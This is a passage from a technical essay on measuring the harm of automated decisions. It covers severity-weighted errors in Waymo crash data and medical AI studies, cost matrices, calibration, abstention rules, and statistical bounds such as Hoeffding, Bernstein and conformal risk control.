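Waymo calculates that human drivers would have had 55 more crashes with a serious injury or death over the same distance. With the 95% reduction, this implies about 58 such crashes for human drivers and three for Waymo. The same arithmetic gives about 1,024 injury crashes for human drivers and 183 for Waymo. So about one in 18 of the human injury crashes would have been serious, compared with one in 61 of Waymo's.

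Waymo's crashes were therefore rarer and, on average, less severe. This is the opposite of detector B, so a lower error rate may also come with a milder mix of errors. The comparison is rough because the human benchmark is adjusted for unreported injury crashes but not for unreported serious ones.

Three events are enough to support a conclusion about serious injuries and deaths combined. With the exact Poisson method that Waymo uses for its crash rates, a count of three has a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 8.8, far below 58. Three events are too few for a conclusion about deaths alone. At most three of these crashes could have been fatal, but it takes far more miles to show a low death rate than a low injury rate.

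The results for single cities are weaker still. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for the Atlanta area, where its cars have driven 8.6 million miles. At the benchmark rate for Atlanta, human drivers would have about 1.9 serious crashes over that distance, and none about 15% of the time. Even for more common outcomes, some categories contain few crashes. Waymo's cars had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with 13 for the benchmark, and the difference is not statistically significant.

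Peer-reviewed work supports the general pattern over shorter distances. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two comparisons by Kusano and colleagues. The earlier one covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. The later one covered 56.7 million miles and, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries. At today's benchmark rate, human drivers would have about 12 serious crashes over that distance, so the 85% figure was probably based on about two events.

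Insurance claims provide another check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population. All of these results apply to the places where Waymo drives, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that its cars use only pre-mapped urban roads.

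A fair comparison here requires sorting crashes by severity, because total crash counts would include many of Waymo's minor crashes but miss most of those involving only human drivers. American rules require Waymo to report contact that causes even minor damage. In 41% of its reported crashes, the collision changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour, which usually means dents and scratches. By contrast, the national road-safety regulator estimates that drivers don't report 60% of crashes that only damage property to the police.

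### How reliable the grades are

Police and insurers grade a crash after it happens, but in the other studies, people or programs had to judge what an error could lead to, and they didn't always agree.

The doctors who rated actions for Wu and colleagues gave concordant scores for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. The researchers counted three scores as concordant if they fell within a three-point range, so scores of 7, 8 and 9 would count, although they stand for mild, moderate and severe harm. The figure therefore shows that the doctors agreed about whether an action was right, but it shows much less about whether they agreed on how severe the harm would be.

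Wu and colleagues acknowledge that judgements of severe harm are noisy. They graded an action as severe only if all three doctors did, and otherwise moved it down a grade. This rule reduces false alarms but misses some real cases. If each doctor independently recognises 90% of truly severe errors, all three will recognise only 73% of them, and the other 27% will get a lower grade.

Human grading is also slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models as judges. In the study of medical advice, a language model decided which of the listed actions each answer contained. It agreed with the doctors slightly better than they agreed with each other, scoring 0.804 against 0.784 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. This is evidence that the model can find actions in a text, but not that it can judge their severity, which the doctors rated.

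Owiredu-Ashley asked three language models from different companies to grade the severity of 188 episodes from L0 to L6, based on plain descriptions. The models' agreement with each other was 0.91 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and each model gave the same grade as the rule-based program in at least 86% of episodes. But the program graded three episodes L6, the worst grade, and all three models graded each of them L4. Three episodes were too few to affect the overall agreement much. Like an error rate, an agreement score is an average, so it can be high even if a model misgrades all the worst cases.

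Other graders have done much worse. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which uses a panel of language models to score medical answers for harm, cites a study by Nasser in which the alpha between language-model judges was about 0.042, barely better than chance. Each judge was consistent with itself, so asking the same one again would have given false reassurance. Owiredu-Ashley suggests that the severity of a completed action is easier to judge than the degree to which a text complies with a harmful request. This is plausible because his scale is based on concrete facts, such as whether an action can be undone.

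### Severity without likelihood

Grading severity without considering how often harm occurs is also a mistake. *HarmProfile* collects more than 80,000 harmful outputs from 23 language models and describes each model by the severity and variety of its failures. Because the collection contains only failures, it can help show how bad a model's failures tend to be, but not how frequent they are.

In *Expected Harm*, Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026) argue that safety tests for language models focus on severity and neglect likelihood. Their metric multiplies the severity of a harm by the probability that a user could carry it out with the help of the model's answer. They estimate that probability from how much expertise, equipment and time the harm would take. They find that models are more likely to refuse requests for harms that are hard to carry out than requests for harms that are easy. If so,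 a test that scores severity alone may give models the most credit for refusing requests that are unlikely to lead to harm.

Their probability comes from ratings of difficulty rather than observed events, so the product is no more reliable than those ratings. But the objection is sound, and it also applies to the medical notes. Anyone who looked only at severity would concentrate on hallucinations and overlook the larger number of major omissions.

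### Ordinary errors and the worst case

The share of errors in the gravest class varies widely between these studies.

| Study | Errors | Gravest class | Errors in that class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues, hallucinations | 191 | Could change diagnosis or treatment | 84 (44%) |
| Asgari and colleagues, omissions | 1,712 | Could change diagnosis or treatment | 286 (17%) |
| Koenecke and colleagues | 187 | Explicitly harmful content | about 71 (38%) |
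| Owiredu-Ashley, all episodes | 94 | L5 or L6 | 4 (4%) |
| Waymo, injury crashes | about 183 | Serious injury or death | about 3 (2%) |

The differences arise partly because the teams used different thresholds for a serious error. A change of treatment is a much lower threshold than a death or serious injury. Even so, the errors in all of these studies vary enough in severity that their number alone would be a poor guide to the harm.

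Graded samples show the spread of ordinary severity well, but they rarely contain the worst case. One in 1,000 of Detector B's errors is catastrophic. If catastrophic errors were equally rare among real hallucinations in medical notes, a sample of 191 would have only a 17% chance of containing one. For the 94 harmful agent episodes, the chance would be 9%. The choice of cases can lower the chance further. Wu and colleagues drew theirs from outpatient questions, which generally concern less urgent problems, so their sample contains few of the emergencies in which bad advice could kill quickly.

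Waymo's data cover its fleet's crashes, whatever their severity, so they would include a catastrophe, but only after people had been hurt. Testers of medical notes and agents, by contrast, can find errors before anyone relies on the system.

Even if a sample did contain the worst case, its grade might not show how bad it was, because the top grade has no upper limit. Wu and colleagues give mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24 in their overall score. They chose the lowest weights that kept the ranking of models stable, and did not try to measure how much worse a severe error is. If we apply these weights to the million decisions of detectors A and B, and count the ordinary errors as mild and B's catastrophic one as severe, A's errors add up to 1,000 and B's to 1,023. That is a difference of about 2%, although B does about 1,000 times as much harm.

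## What changes when each kind of error is given a cost?

Setting a cost in advance for each kind of error takes much less work than having experts grade errors one at a time, as Wu and colleagues did. A yes-or-no detector can make only two kinds of error, missing a dangerous case or raising a false alarm over a safe one. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, give the example of airport security, where missing a passenger with a bomb is far worse than searching an innocent one, although the 0-1 loss scores both mistakes as 1.

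This matters most when danger is rare. If one case in 1,000 is dangerous, a detector that never flags anything has an error rate of 0.1%, the same as detectors A and B, but misses every dangerous case. Ling and Sheng note that ordinary learning methods tend to produce such classifiers when one class is very rare. If all errors really have the same cost, such a classifier is often the best these methods can produce.

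### The cost matrix and the threshold

A cost matrix is a table that gives the cost of each predicted class for each true class. For example, a matrix might make a miss cost 1,000 times as much as a false alarm and assign no cost to correct answers.

| | Case is safe | Case is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Detector passes it | 0 | 1,000 |
| Detector flags it | 1 | 0 |

How people should choose such numbers is a separate question. Once they have them, the best decision follows from a rule that Elkan (2001) set out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*: predict the class with the lowest expected cost. If P(j|x) is the probability that input x belongs to class j, and C(i, j) is the cost of predicting class i when the truth is j, the expected cost of predicting i is

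R(i|x) = Σ P(j|x) × C(i, j), summed over all classes j.

With two classes the rule reduces to a threshold. Let p be the probability that a case is dangerous. Flagging it costs c(false alarm) if it is safe, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × c(false alarm). Passing it costs c(miss) if it is dangerous, so the expected cost of passing is p × c(miss). Flagging is at least as good when

(1 − p) × c(false alarm) ≤ p × c(miss),

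which rearranges to

p ≥ c(false alarm) / (c(false alarm) + c(miss)).

For the matrix above, the threshold is 1/1,001, or just under 0.1%. Suppose a case has a 0.2% chance of being dangerous. Passing it has an expected cost of 2 and flagging it has an expected cost of 0.998, so the detector should flag it even though the case is almost certainly safe. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large credit card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate. When both errors cost the same, the threshold is 50%, so a classifier that minimises its error rate picks the more probable class.

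Only the ratio of the two costs affects the threshold. Multiplying every entry in the cost matrix by the same positive number only changes the unit, and adding the same number to every entry only changes the baseline, so neither affects any decision. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) points out that there is no single threshold with more than two classes, but the rule of choosing the lowest expected cost still applies.

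### Matrices that make sense

Correct answers may have costs too. Catching a dangerous case may require an expensive investigation, for example. The threshold then becomes

[c(false alarm) − c(correct pass)] / [c(false alarm) − c(correct pass) + c(miss) − c(correct flag)].

Elkan's "reasonableness" conditions require the wrong answer to cost more than the right one, for both safe and dangerous cases. If a false alarm cost no more than a correct pass while a miss still cost more than a correct flag, the best policy would be to flag everything. If a miss cost no more than a correct flag while a false alarm still cost more than a correct pass, the best policy would be to flag nothing. A company could end up with the second kind of cost matrix by accident if it counted the price of investigating a dangerous case but not the damage from missing one.

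Elkan also warns against measuring the entries of a cost matrix from different baselines. A well-known set of German credit data came with a matrix in which rejecting a customer who would have repaid costs 1, approving one who defaults costs 5, and correct decisions cost 0. But a bank that rejects an applicant has the same cash flow whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so the two entries for rejection should be equal. Suppose the bank has four customers, one for each entry in the matrix. It gains 1 from the approved customer who repays and loses 5 on the one who defaults, for a net loss of 4. If it had instead lent to four customers who all repaid, it would have gained 4. The two outcomes differ by 8, but the matrix gives them total costs of 6 and 0, a difference of only 6.

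The faulty matrix still leads to the right decisions. Setting both rejection entries to 0 and the entry for a good loan to −1 removes the inconsistency, but the threshold for rejecting an applicant remains a 1/6 chance of default. Ling and Sheng show that adding a constant to one column never changes a decision. So a matrix may lead to the right decisions and still give the wrong total for the harm they cause.

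### Changing the training data instead

Some learning methods output only a class, without a probability, and act as if the threshold were 50%. Elkan proved that changing the mix of training examples can move their threshold. To make a method with a built-in threshold p₀ act as if its threshold were p\*, multiply the number of safe examples by

[p\* / (1 − p\*)] × [(1 − p₀) / p₀].

If p₀ is 50%, this is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss, which is 1/1,000 in our example. With a million training examples, 1,000 of them dangerous, the team would keep all the dangerous ones and 999 of the 999,000 safe ones. If the method accepts weighted examples, the team could instead keep every example and give each safe one a weight of 1/1,000.

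He then advised against relying on this, arguing that changing the balance has little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian methods and decision trees produce. He recommended training on the data as they are and applying the threshold to the estimated probabilities. For decision trees, he also recommended smoothing the estimates and not pruning, because pruning often reduces a tree to a single branch that puts every case in the common class.

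Rebalancing also changes the probabilities a classifier outputs. Elkan's second theorem gives the correction, which is easiest to state in odds, the chance that a case is dangerous divided by the chance that it is safe. Converting from one base rate to another multiplies the odds by the ratio of the new base odds to the old. If a detector trained on equal numbers of safe and dangerous examples gives a case a 50% chance of being dangerous, the odds are 1 to 1. In a population where one case in 1,000 is dangerous, the correct odds are 1 to 999, a probability of 0.1%. If a team cuts the safe examples to 1/1,000 of their number and then applies the 1/1,001 threshold without the correction, it accounts for the costs twice and would flag cases with about a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous.

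### Estimates near 0.1%

Elkan's rule gives the best decision when the probabilities are right. With a threshold of 1/1,001, the detector has to distinguish a 0.05% chance of danger from a 0.2% chance, and it has few dangerous examples to learn from.

Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, calculated what a wrong estimate costs. Take all the cases to which a classifier gives the same probability, and compare that estimate with the share of them that really are dangerous. If both lie on the same side of the threshold, the error costs nothing. If they lie on opposite sides, the extra cost per case, compared with the decision that correct estimates would have led to, is

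(c(false alarm) + c(miss)) × |true share − threshold|.

Suppose our detector estimates a 0.05% chance of danger for a group of cases when the true share is 0.5%. It passes them at an expected cost of 5 each, although flagging them would have cost about 1, so the mistake costs about 4 per case. If it instead estimates 0.5% when the true share is 0.05%, it flags cases at a cost of about 1 when passing them would have cost 0.5. An overestimate can never add more than the cost of one false alarm per case, whereas an underestimate can add up to 1,000 times that. A cautious team could therefore lower the threshold further and accept more false alarms.

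Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, is hard to check at this level. *External validation of clinical prediction models* repeats the advice that a validation study needs at least 100 events, and preferably more than 250. At an event rate of 0.1%, that means about 100,000 or 250,000 cases. Suppose a team finds 10 dangerous cases among 10,000 to which its detector gave a probability of 0.1%. The 95% interval for the true share runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%, so the team still doesn't know on which side of the threshold these cases belong. Even common outcomes need a lot of data. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* simulated studies of 100 patients, about 43 of whom had the event. The calibration curves varied widely between studies, even though the model was perfectly calibrated by construction.

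Most published calibration figures are little help for low thresholds. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts cases into bins by predicted probability and averages the gap between prediction and outcome. With ten equal bins, every case with a predicted probability below 10% goes into the same bin. If one case in 1,000 were dangerous, a detector that gave every case a probability of zero would have an expected calibration error of only 0.1%, but it would never flag anything.

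By this measure, Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found errors well above 0.1% even in good models. In his most unbalanced data set, 34 of 2,417 cases (1.4%) were in the rare class. Without any rebalancing, the models had a calibration error of 0.8%. Deleting common cases until the classes were equal raised it to 39.5%. Liu traced most of that increase to the size of the remaining training set, about 50 cases, since a random balanced sample of the same size did equally badly. SMOTE, a popular method that creates extra rare cases by interpolating between real ones, did much less damage, and a final recalibration step brought the error down to 0.6%. That is still six times our threshold, and the rare class here was 14 times as common as one in 1,000.

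Recalibration may not always work. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) cites simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which it could not always repair models trained on rebalanced data. Liu's success with recalibration may not extend to the lowest probabilities, because his measure averages over wide bins. Simulations in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) found that calibration gets worse as the rare class gets rarer. According to the SMOTE review, none of the 71 empirical studies it examined reported a calibration measure, and *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* found that developers had assessed calibration for only a third of the medical models in use.

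Direct evidence on calibration at probabilities around 0.1% is scarce. *EVEREST* (2026), a system for forecasting solar flares, has a similar base rate, with 104 flaring periods and 71,625 quiet ones. But the paper reports calibration separately for flaring and quiet periods. Every case within each group has the same outcome, so these figures can't show whether flares follow 0.1% of the forecasts that give a 0.1% chance.

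Language models that classify text may also give scores too coarse for a fine threshold. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) asked nine models how confident they were in yes-or-no answers on three data sets. Across 25 combinations of model and data, the number of distinct levels of stated confidence ranged from 1 to 13. Recalibration can change the levels' values but can't create new levels. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined guards, which are models that screen content for harm. For one guard that reasons before answering, 99.8% of scores were practically zero or one. Another that outputs only a label had a calibration error of 4.3%, or 1.5% after adjustment. Neither study used events as rare as one in 1,000.

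The detector doesn't need accurate probabilities everywhere. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that a classifier used at one cost ratio needs to be calibrated only at the corresponding threshold, and that ranking is enough for cases above or below it. A team can also try many thresholds on labelled data and keep the one with the lowest total cost, which Ling and Sheng call empirical thresholding. The data must still include enough dangerous cases to find the right threshold.

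Good calibration can also conceal dangerous cases. Imagine 10,000 cases, all with an estimated probability of 0.05%, of which five turn out to be dangerous. The estimate is right on average, but it is low enough that the rule passes every case, and the five misses cost 5,000. If all five come from a recognisable group of 100 cases, flagging that group would have cost only 95. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the variation hidden within one estimated probability the grouping loss. Changing the threshold or recalibrating doesn't remove it, because the classifier has to learn to tell the cases apart.

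Even a system with good estimates may not act on them. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave small language models the costs of both kinds of error and asked for a probability and a decision. The models often chose actions that contradicted their own probabilities, or changed their probabilities when only the costs had changed. Training on worked examples reduced both faults substantially. The lowest threshold in these tests was 9.1%, about 90 times ours.

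### Costs that differ from case to case

A fixed matrix assigns the same cost to every miss, but a bank loses more by approving a fraudulent payment of $5,000 than one of $50. Elkan gives a matrix for this situation, in benefits rather than costs. Refusing a fraudulent payment of x dollars is worth $20, because it may prevent further fraud. Refusing a legitimate one loses $20 by annoying the customer, approving a legitimate one earns 0.02x, and approving a fraudulent one loses x. Comparing the expected benefits shows that the bank should refuse when the probability of fraud is at least

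(20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x).

The threshold is 23% for a $50 payment and 2.3% for a $5,000 one.

The bank knows the amount at stake when it decides, but often that amount is uncertain. Scott (2011) covers this case in *Surrogate Losses and Regret Bounds for Cost-Sensitive Classification with Example-Dependent Costs*. Each input x comes with an unknown amount Z, and the classifier must predict whether Z is above a fixed number γ. A wrong prediction costs |Z − γ|. His example is a charity that pays $0.32 to send a letter. Failing to write to someone who would have given $20 costs $19.68, and writing to someone who gives nothing costs $0.32. In a safety application, Z could be the harm a case would do if the detector let it through, and γ the cost of stopping it.

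Scott shows that the best rule is to flag a case when h(x), the average of Z among cases with input x, is greater than γ, that is, when the expected harm is greater than the cost of stopping it. The rule treats a 0.01% chance of a million units of harm the same as a 50% chance of 200, since both average 100. Elkan's threshold is the special case in which Z takes only two values. For example, if Z is 1,001 for a dangerous case and 0 for a safe one, and γ is 1, then a miss costs 1,000, a false alarm costs 1, and the rule flags a case when p exceeds 1/1,001.

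As with the 0-1 loss, this cost is hard to minimise directly, so training uses a surrogate. One option is a weighted version of the hinge loss. If the classifier gives a case the score t, with positive scores meaning "flag", the loss is

|Z − γ| × max(0, 1 − s × t),

where s is +1 if Z is greater than γ and −1 otherwise. A score at least 1 unit on the correct side costs nothing. Anything less costs more the further it is from that point, in proportion to what is at stake.

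Lowering a surrogate loss doesn't always lower the real cost. Scott's regret bound gives a guarantee for the weighted hinge loss: for any scoring rule and any distribution of cases,

excess cost ≤ excess surrogate loss.

Excess here means the difference from the lowest value any rule could achieve. If training gets the average surrogate loss to within 0.05 of its minimum, the average cost of the decisions is also within 0.05 of its minimum.

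For other common surrogates, such as the logistic and exponential losses, the guarantee is weaker. If the amounts are bounded, or their tails are as thin as a normal distribution's, Scott bounds the excess cost by a constant times the square root of the excess surrogate loss, once that loss is small enough. Reducing the excess surrogate loss a hundredfold then reduces the bound only tenfold. He also proves a version for heavier tails, provided that large deviations from the average become rare fast enough, which holds if the variance of Z is bounded.

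These bounds compare a classifier with the best possible one, which may still do a lot of harm if the dangerous cases can't be identified from the inputs. They also concern true averages, which can be far from the averages over the training data when disasters are rare. For example, a sample of detector B's errors often won't include the catastrophic one.

### A separate limit on misses

Sometimes people agree that misses must be rare but not on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In that case, they can use Neyman-Pearson classification, which sets a limit on one kind of error and then makes the other as rare as possible. For example, a team might consider only detectors that miss at most one dangerous case in 1,000, and choose the one with the fewest false alarms.

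*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) describes the usual way to set the threshold. The team ranks the scores of a sample and picks one as the threshold, so that the true error rate exceeds the limit only with a small, known probability. To limit misses, the sample must consist of dangerous cases. Suppose the team scores a fresh sample of them and sets the threshold at the lowest score, so that the detector flags them all. The true miss rate exceeds 0.1% only if no score in the sample fell in the lowest 0.1% of the scores that dangerous cases get. The chance of that falls below 5% at 2,995 cases, the same number as in a clean test of the error rate, but here all of them must be dangerous. If the team uses the second-lowest score instead, which allows one miss in the sample, it needs 4,742.

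Safe cases don't count towards this total. If one case in 1,000 is dangerous, the team would have to check about three million ordinary cases to find 2,995 dangerous ones, and would need a reliable way to recognise them. An ordinary test of 2,995 cases would contain about three dangerous ones. If the detector made no errors on that test, the 95% upper bound would be 0.1% for its overall error rate but 63% for its miss rate. Teams can write dangerous cases themselves or collect them from past incidents, but the guarantee then covers cases like those, which may differ from the ones the detector will meet.

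Limiting misses and false alarms separately doesn't require calibrated probabilities, only a score that ranks dangerous cases above safe ones. It can also give a tighter bound on expected cost. If a miss costs 1,000 units and a false alarm costs 1, an overall error rate of at most 0.1% limits the expected cost to 1 unit per decision. If the team instead knows that one case in 1,000 is dangerous, and that the detector misses at most 0.1% of dangerous cases and raises false alarms on at most 1% of safe ones, the bound is about 0.011 units.

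But the detector may raise a very large number of false alarms. If one of the 2,995 dangerous cases looks perfectly harmless, the threshold drops to its score and the detector may flag nearly everything. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for content moderators, shows how the two errors can trade off in existing systems. Four specialised guards all raised fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose language model, which wrongly flagged 32.9% of harmless items. But two of them, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 34.5% and 50.2% of the harmful items. Some of these misses may involve kinds of harm that the guards are not documented to cover.

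An error rate also depends on which cases it is calculated over. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) measures the false omission rate, the share of passed cases that are dangerous. When harmful items are rare, this rate can be low even if a guard misses many of them. If one item in 1,000 is harmful and a guard misses 34.5% of the harmful items, only about 0.03% of the items it passes are harmful.

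A limit on misses lets a team choose a detector without first agreeing on costs, but the choice still implies a cost ratio. Neyman and Pearson proved that the best detector under such a limit flags a case when the ratio of its likelihood under the dangerous class to its likelihood under the safe class is high enough. This is equivalent to setting a threshold on the probability of danger, and each threshold corresponds to a cost ratio. If the limit leads to a threshold of 2%, the team is in effect treating a miss as 49 times as costly as a false alarm. The team can calculate this ratio afterwards and ask whether it seems right.

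### Paying to abstain

A classifier can abstain and leave the decision to a person or a safe default, but abstaining also has a cost. C. K. Chow's rule is to abstain when that cost is lower than the expected cost of the classifier's best decision.

Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer 0 and an abstention d. If the most probable class has probability q, answering with that class has an expected cost of 1 − q. Abstaining costs d, so the classifier should abstain when

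1 − q > d, or q < 1 − d.

If abstaining costs a fifth as much as an error, the classifier should answer only when its answer has at least an 80% chance of being correct. With two classes, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 50%, so abstaining never lowers the expected cost if it costs at least half as much as an error.

The rule needs a small change when misses and false alarms have different costs. Let a review cost r, and suppose the reviewer always decides correctly. With our matrix, passing a case costs 1,000p on average and flagging it costs 1 − p, so review is the cheapest option when

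r/1,000 < p < 1 − r.

Suppose a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, and a review costs a tenth as much as a false alarm. The detector should then send for review every case with a probability of danger between 0.01% and 90%. At a probability of 0.05%, for example, passing the case has an expected cost of 0.5 false alarms, flagging it about 1, and reviewing it 0.1. Review can therefore save money, but it also lowers the threshold below which the detector passes a case from 0.1% to 0.01%, where probabilities are even harder to estimate.

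Real reviewers make mistakes. If they miss 5% of the dangerous cases they see, the expected cost of a review rises to 0.1 + 50p. The lower threshold hardly moves, but the upper one falls from 90% to about 1.8%. The detector should then block cases above the upper threshold without review, because the risk that a reviewer misses a dangerous case gives review a higher expected cost than blocking, even counting false alarms.

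Recent studies of language models show how much the rule depends on good confidence scores. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) assigns systems that sort support requests a cost of 0 for a right answer, 1 for abstaining and 5 for an error. Thresholds chosen on separate data lowered the cost for all four trained classifiers. But under the fixed break-even rule, seven set-ups that prompted a language model abstained on every request. According to the paper, this prevents unreliable scores from causing errors but doesn't make the classifiers any better. Handing every request to a person costs 1 per request, the same as having no classifier.

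*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, sets the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an undetected error. By Chow's reasoning, a moderator should then trust any answer with more than a 36% chance of being right. The study instead chose the threshold by trying values between 0.35 and 0.70, and the best was consistently near 0.5. This may be because the confidence scores were too high, so that a score of 0.5 meant a less than 50% chance of being right.

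### One number in each cell

A cost matrix can distinguish between detectors with the same 0-1 loss. Suppose one detector makes 1,000 false alarms and another makes 1,000 misses. Under our matrix, which assigns a cost of 1 to each false alarm and 1,000 to each miss, their total costs are 1,000 and 1,000,000.

The cost matrix can't distinguish A from B if all their errors are of the same kind. Suppose that all 1,000 errors each detector makes over a million decisions are misses. If the matrix sets the cost of a miss at 10, which is what nearly all of them cost, each detector has a total cost of 10,000. If it uses the average over both detectors' errors, about 5,010, each has a total cost of about 5 million. The totals are equal whatever cost the matrix assigns to a miss, because both detectors make the same number of misses.

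The tail average, a more cautious summary, doesn't help either. With this kind of matrix, the cost of a decision can take only three values, so the tail average depends only on how often each of the two errors occurs, much as it did for the 0-1 loss.

If we gave B its own matrix, with 10,009.99 as the average severity in the cell for misses, the expected harm would be correct. But to fill in that cell, we would already have to know how severe B's errors are.

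Another option is to divide dangerous cases into ordinary and catastrophic ones, each with its own cost. B's worst error would then stand out, provided that somebody had thought of the category in advance and could recognise the cases that belong in it. To certify that a detector misses at most 0.1% of catastrophic cases, a team would need to test it on 2,995 of them and find that it caught every one. Catastrophes also vary in size, so a single cost would again represent a range of harms.

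## How much testing does a bound on expected harm take?

Suppose a team wants to show at 95% confidence that a detector's expected harm is at most 0.1 units per decision. For each test case, it records how much harm the detector's answer would do. Detectors A and C meet the limit, with expected harms of 0.01 and 0.02. Detector B's expected harm is about 10.01, roughly 100 times the limit. Assume the team also knows the harm ceiling, which is 10 million units, the harm from detector B's worst error.

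An error-rate bound would work only for a detector that almost never errs. Expected harm is at most the error rate times the ceiling, so the team would have to show that the detector errs at most once in 100 million decisions. That takes about 300 million tests without an error. Detector A would almost certainly err within the first few thousand tests, although its errors are mild. To certify it, the team needs a bound that uses the recorded amounts of harm.

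### A bound from the range alone

Wassily Hoeffding published the best-known bound of this kind in 1963. It applies to independent cases whose harm lies between 0 and a known ceiling. If the team tests n cases, the chance that the average harm in the test falls short of the true expected harm by some margin or more is at most

exp(−2 × n × margin² / ceiling²).

Setting this chance to 5% gives

margin = ceiling × √(ln 20 / 2n).

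*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same formula, in general form, for certifying the average performance of a system from a limited number of trial runs. Solving for n gives the number of tests:

n = ceiling² × ln 20 / (2 × margin²).

With a ceiling of 10 million and a margin of 0.1, n is about 1.5 × 10^16. At a million tests a second, that would take about 475 years. Even then, the detector would pass only if the tests found no harm at all, because the margin equals the whole limit of 0.1. Detector A's average of 0.01 leaves a margin of 0.09, which takes about 1.85 × 10^16 tests.

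The formula squares both the ceiling and the margin, so a ceiling ten times higher takes 100 times as many tests, as does a margin ten times smaller. The inequality is loose even for counting errors, where the ceiling is 1. For a margin of 0.1%, it requires 1.5 million tests, while the exact calculation requires only 2,995 if there are no errors.

### What the variance adds

Hoeffding's bound is so loose because it has to hold for the most erratic detector the range allows, one that does no harm on half its decisions and 10 million units on the other half. The variance of that detector's harm is 2.5 × 10^13. The variance is much smaller for a detector with an expected harm of 0.1. No harm exceeds the ceiling of 10 million, so the square of any harm is at most the ceiling times the harm, and the variance is therefore at most the ceiling times the expected harm. That limit is 1 million, which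 is 25 million times smaller than the variance for the most erratic detector.

Bounds named after Sergei Bernstein take advantage of this. The empirical version estimates the variance from the test itself, so the team doesn't have to know it beforehand. Maurer (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, a paper with Massimiliano Pontil, improved the constants, and *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, states the result for losses between 0 and 1. Rescaled to our ceiling, it says that with 95% confidence

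expected harm ≤ average harm in the test + √(2 × v × ln 40 / n) + 7 × ceiling × ln 40 / (3 × (n − 1)),

where v is the variance of the recorded harms.

Detector A passes after about 956 million tests, when the three terms are 0.01, 0.00003 and 0.09. The middle term is tiny because the recorded harms vary so little. Nearly all of the bound comes from the last term, which doesn't depend on the test results. A detector that did no harm in any test would pass after about 861 million tests, roughly one 17-millionth of the number needed with Hoeffding's inequality. The number of tests now grows in proportion to the ceiling rather than to its square.

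A better formula could reduce that number by a factor of about three at most. A detector that does 10 million units of harm slightly more often than once in 100 million decisions, and no harm otherwise, has an expected harm just over the limit. But a test of fewer than about 300 million cases has more than a 5% chance of containing no catastrophe, and the results would then look like those of a harmless detector. Any method that passed a harmless-looking detector on fewer tests would therefore pass this one more than 5% of the time. The smallest possible number of tests is ln 20 × ceiling / limit, so the number needed is always of the order of the ceiling divided by the limit, here 100 million.

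### Conformal risk control

The bounds above assess a detector that is already fixed. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, proposed a way to choose a detector's setting, such as the score above which it flags a case, so that its expected harm stays within a limit. The method needs n calibration cases with known answers, and it makes four main assumptions:

- The calibration cases and the next case are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition.
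- No case does more harm than the ceiling at any setting.
- For each case, a more cautious setting never costs more than a less cautious one.
- At the most cautious setting, no case does more harm than the limit. A detector that flags everything meets this condition if only misses count as harm.

For each setting, the team adds up the harm over the n calibration cases, adds the ceiling once to allow for the worst possible next case, and divides by n + 1. It then picks the least cautious setting whose result is within the limit. If no setting qualifies, it uses the most cautious one.

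For example, with a ceiling of 100, a limit of 5 and 49 calibration cases, the total, including the added 100, can be at most 5 × 50 = 250. The team therefore picks the least cautious setting at which harm on the calibration cases totals at most 150 units.

To see why this works, suppose the team already knew how much harm the next case would do at every setting. It could then find the least cautious setting at which the average harm over all n + 1 cases is within the limit. Because the cases are exchangeable, the next one is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected harm at that setting equals the average and is also within the limit. The team doesn't know the next case's harm, so it uses the ceiling, which is at least as high. The setting it chooses is therefore at least as cautious, and because extra caution never increases harm, the expected harm is still within the limit.

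This guarantee is weaker than the 95% certificates above. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that its average runs over the choice of calibration cases as well as over the next case. Some teams will therefore draw an unlucky calibration set and get a detector whose expected harm is above the limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a model that marks polyps in images of the gut, aiming to miss at most 10% of the polyp area on average. In each of 1,000 random splits, they calibrated it on 1,000 images and tested it on 781 others. The average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so it probably exceeded 10% in nearly half of the splits.

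In that experiment the ceiling was 1, for a model that misses the whole polyp. Applied to our detectors, the rule gives a much larger number. Suppose that the calibration cases do no harm at all at the chosen setting. The total is then just the ceiling, and the rule requires

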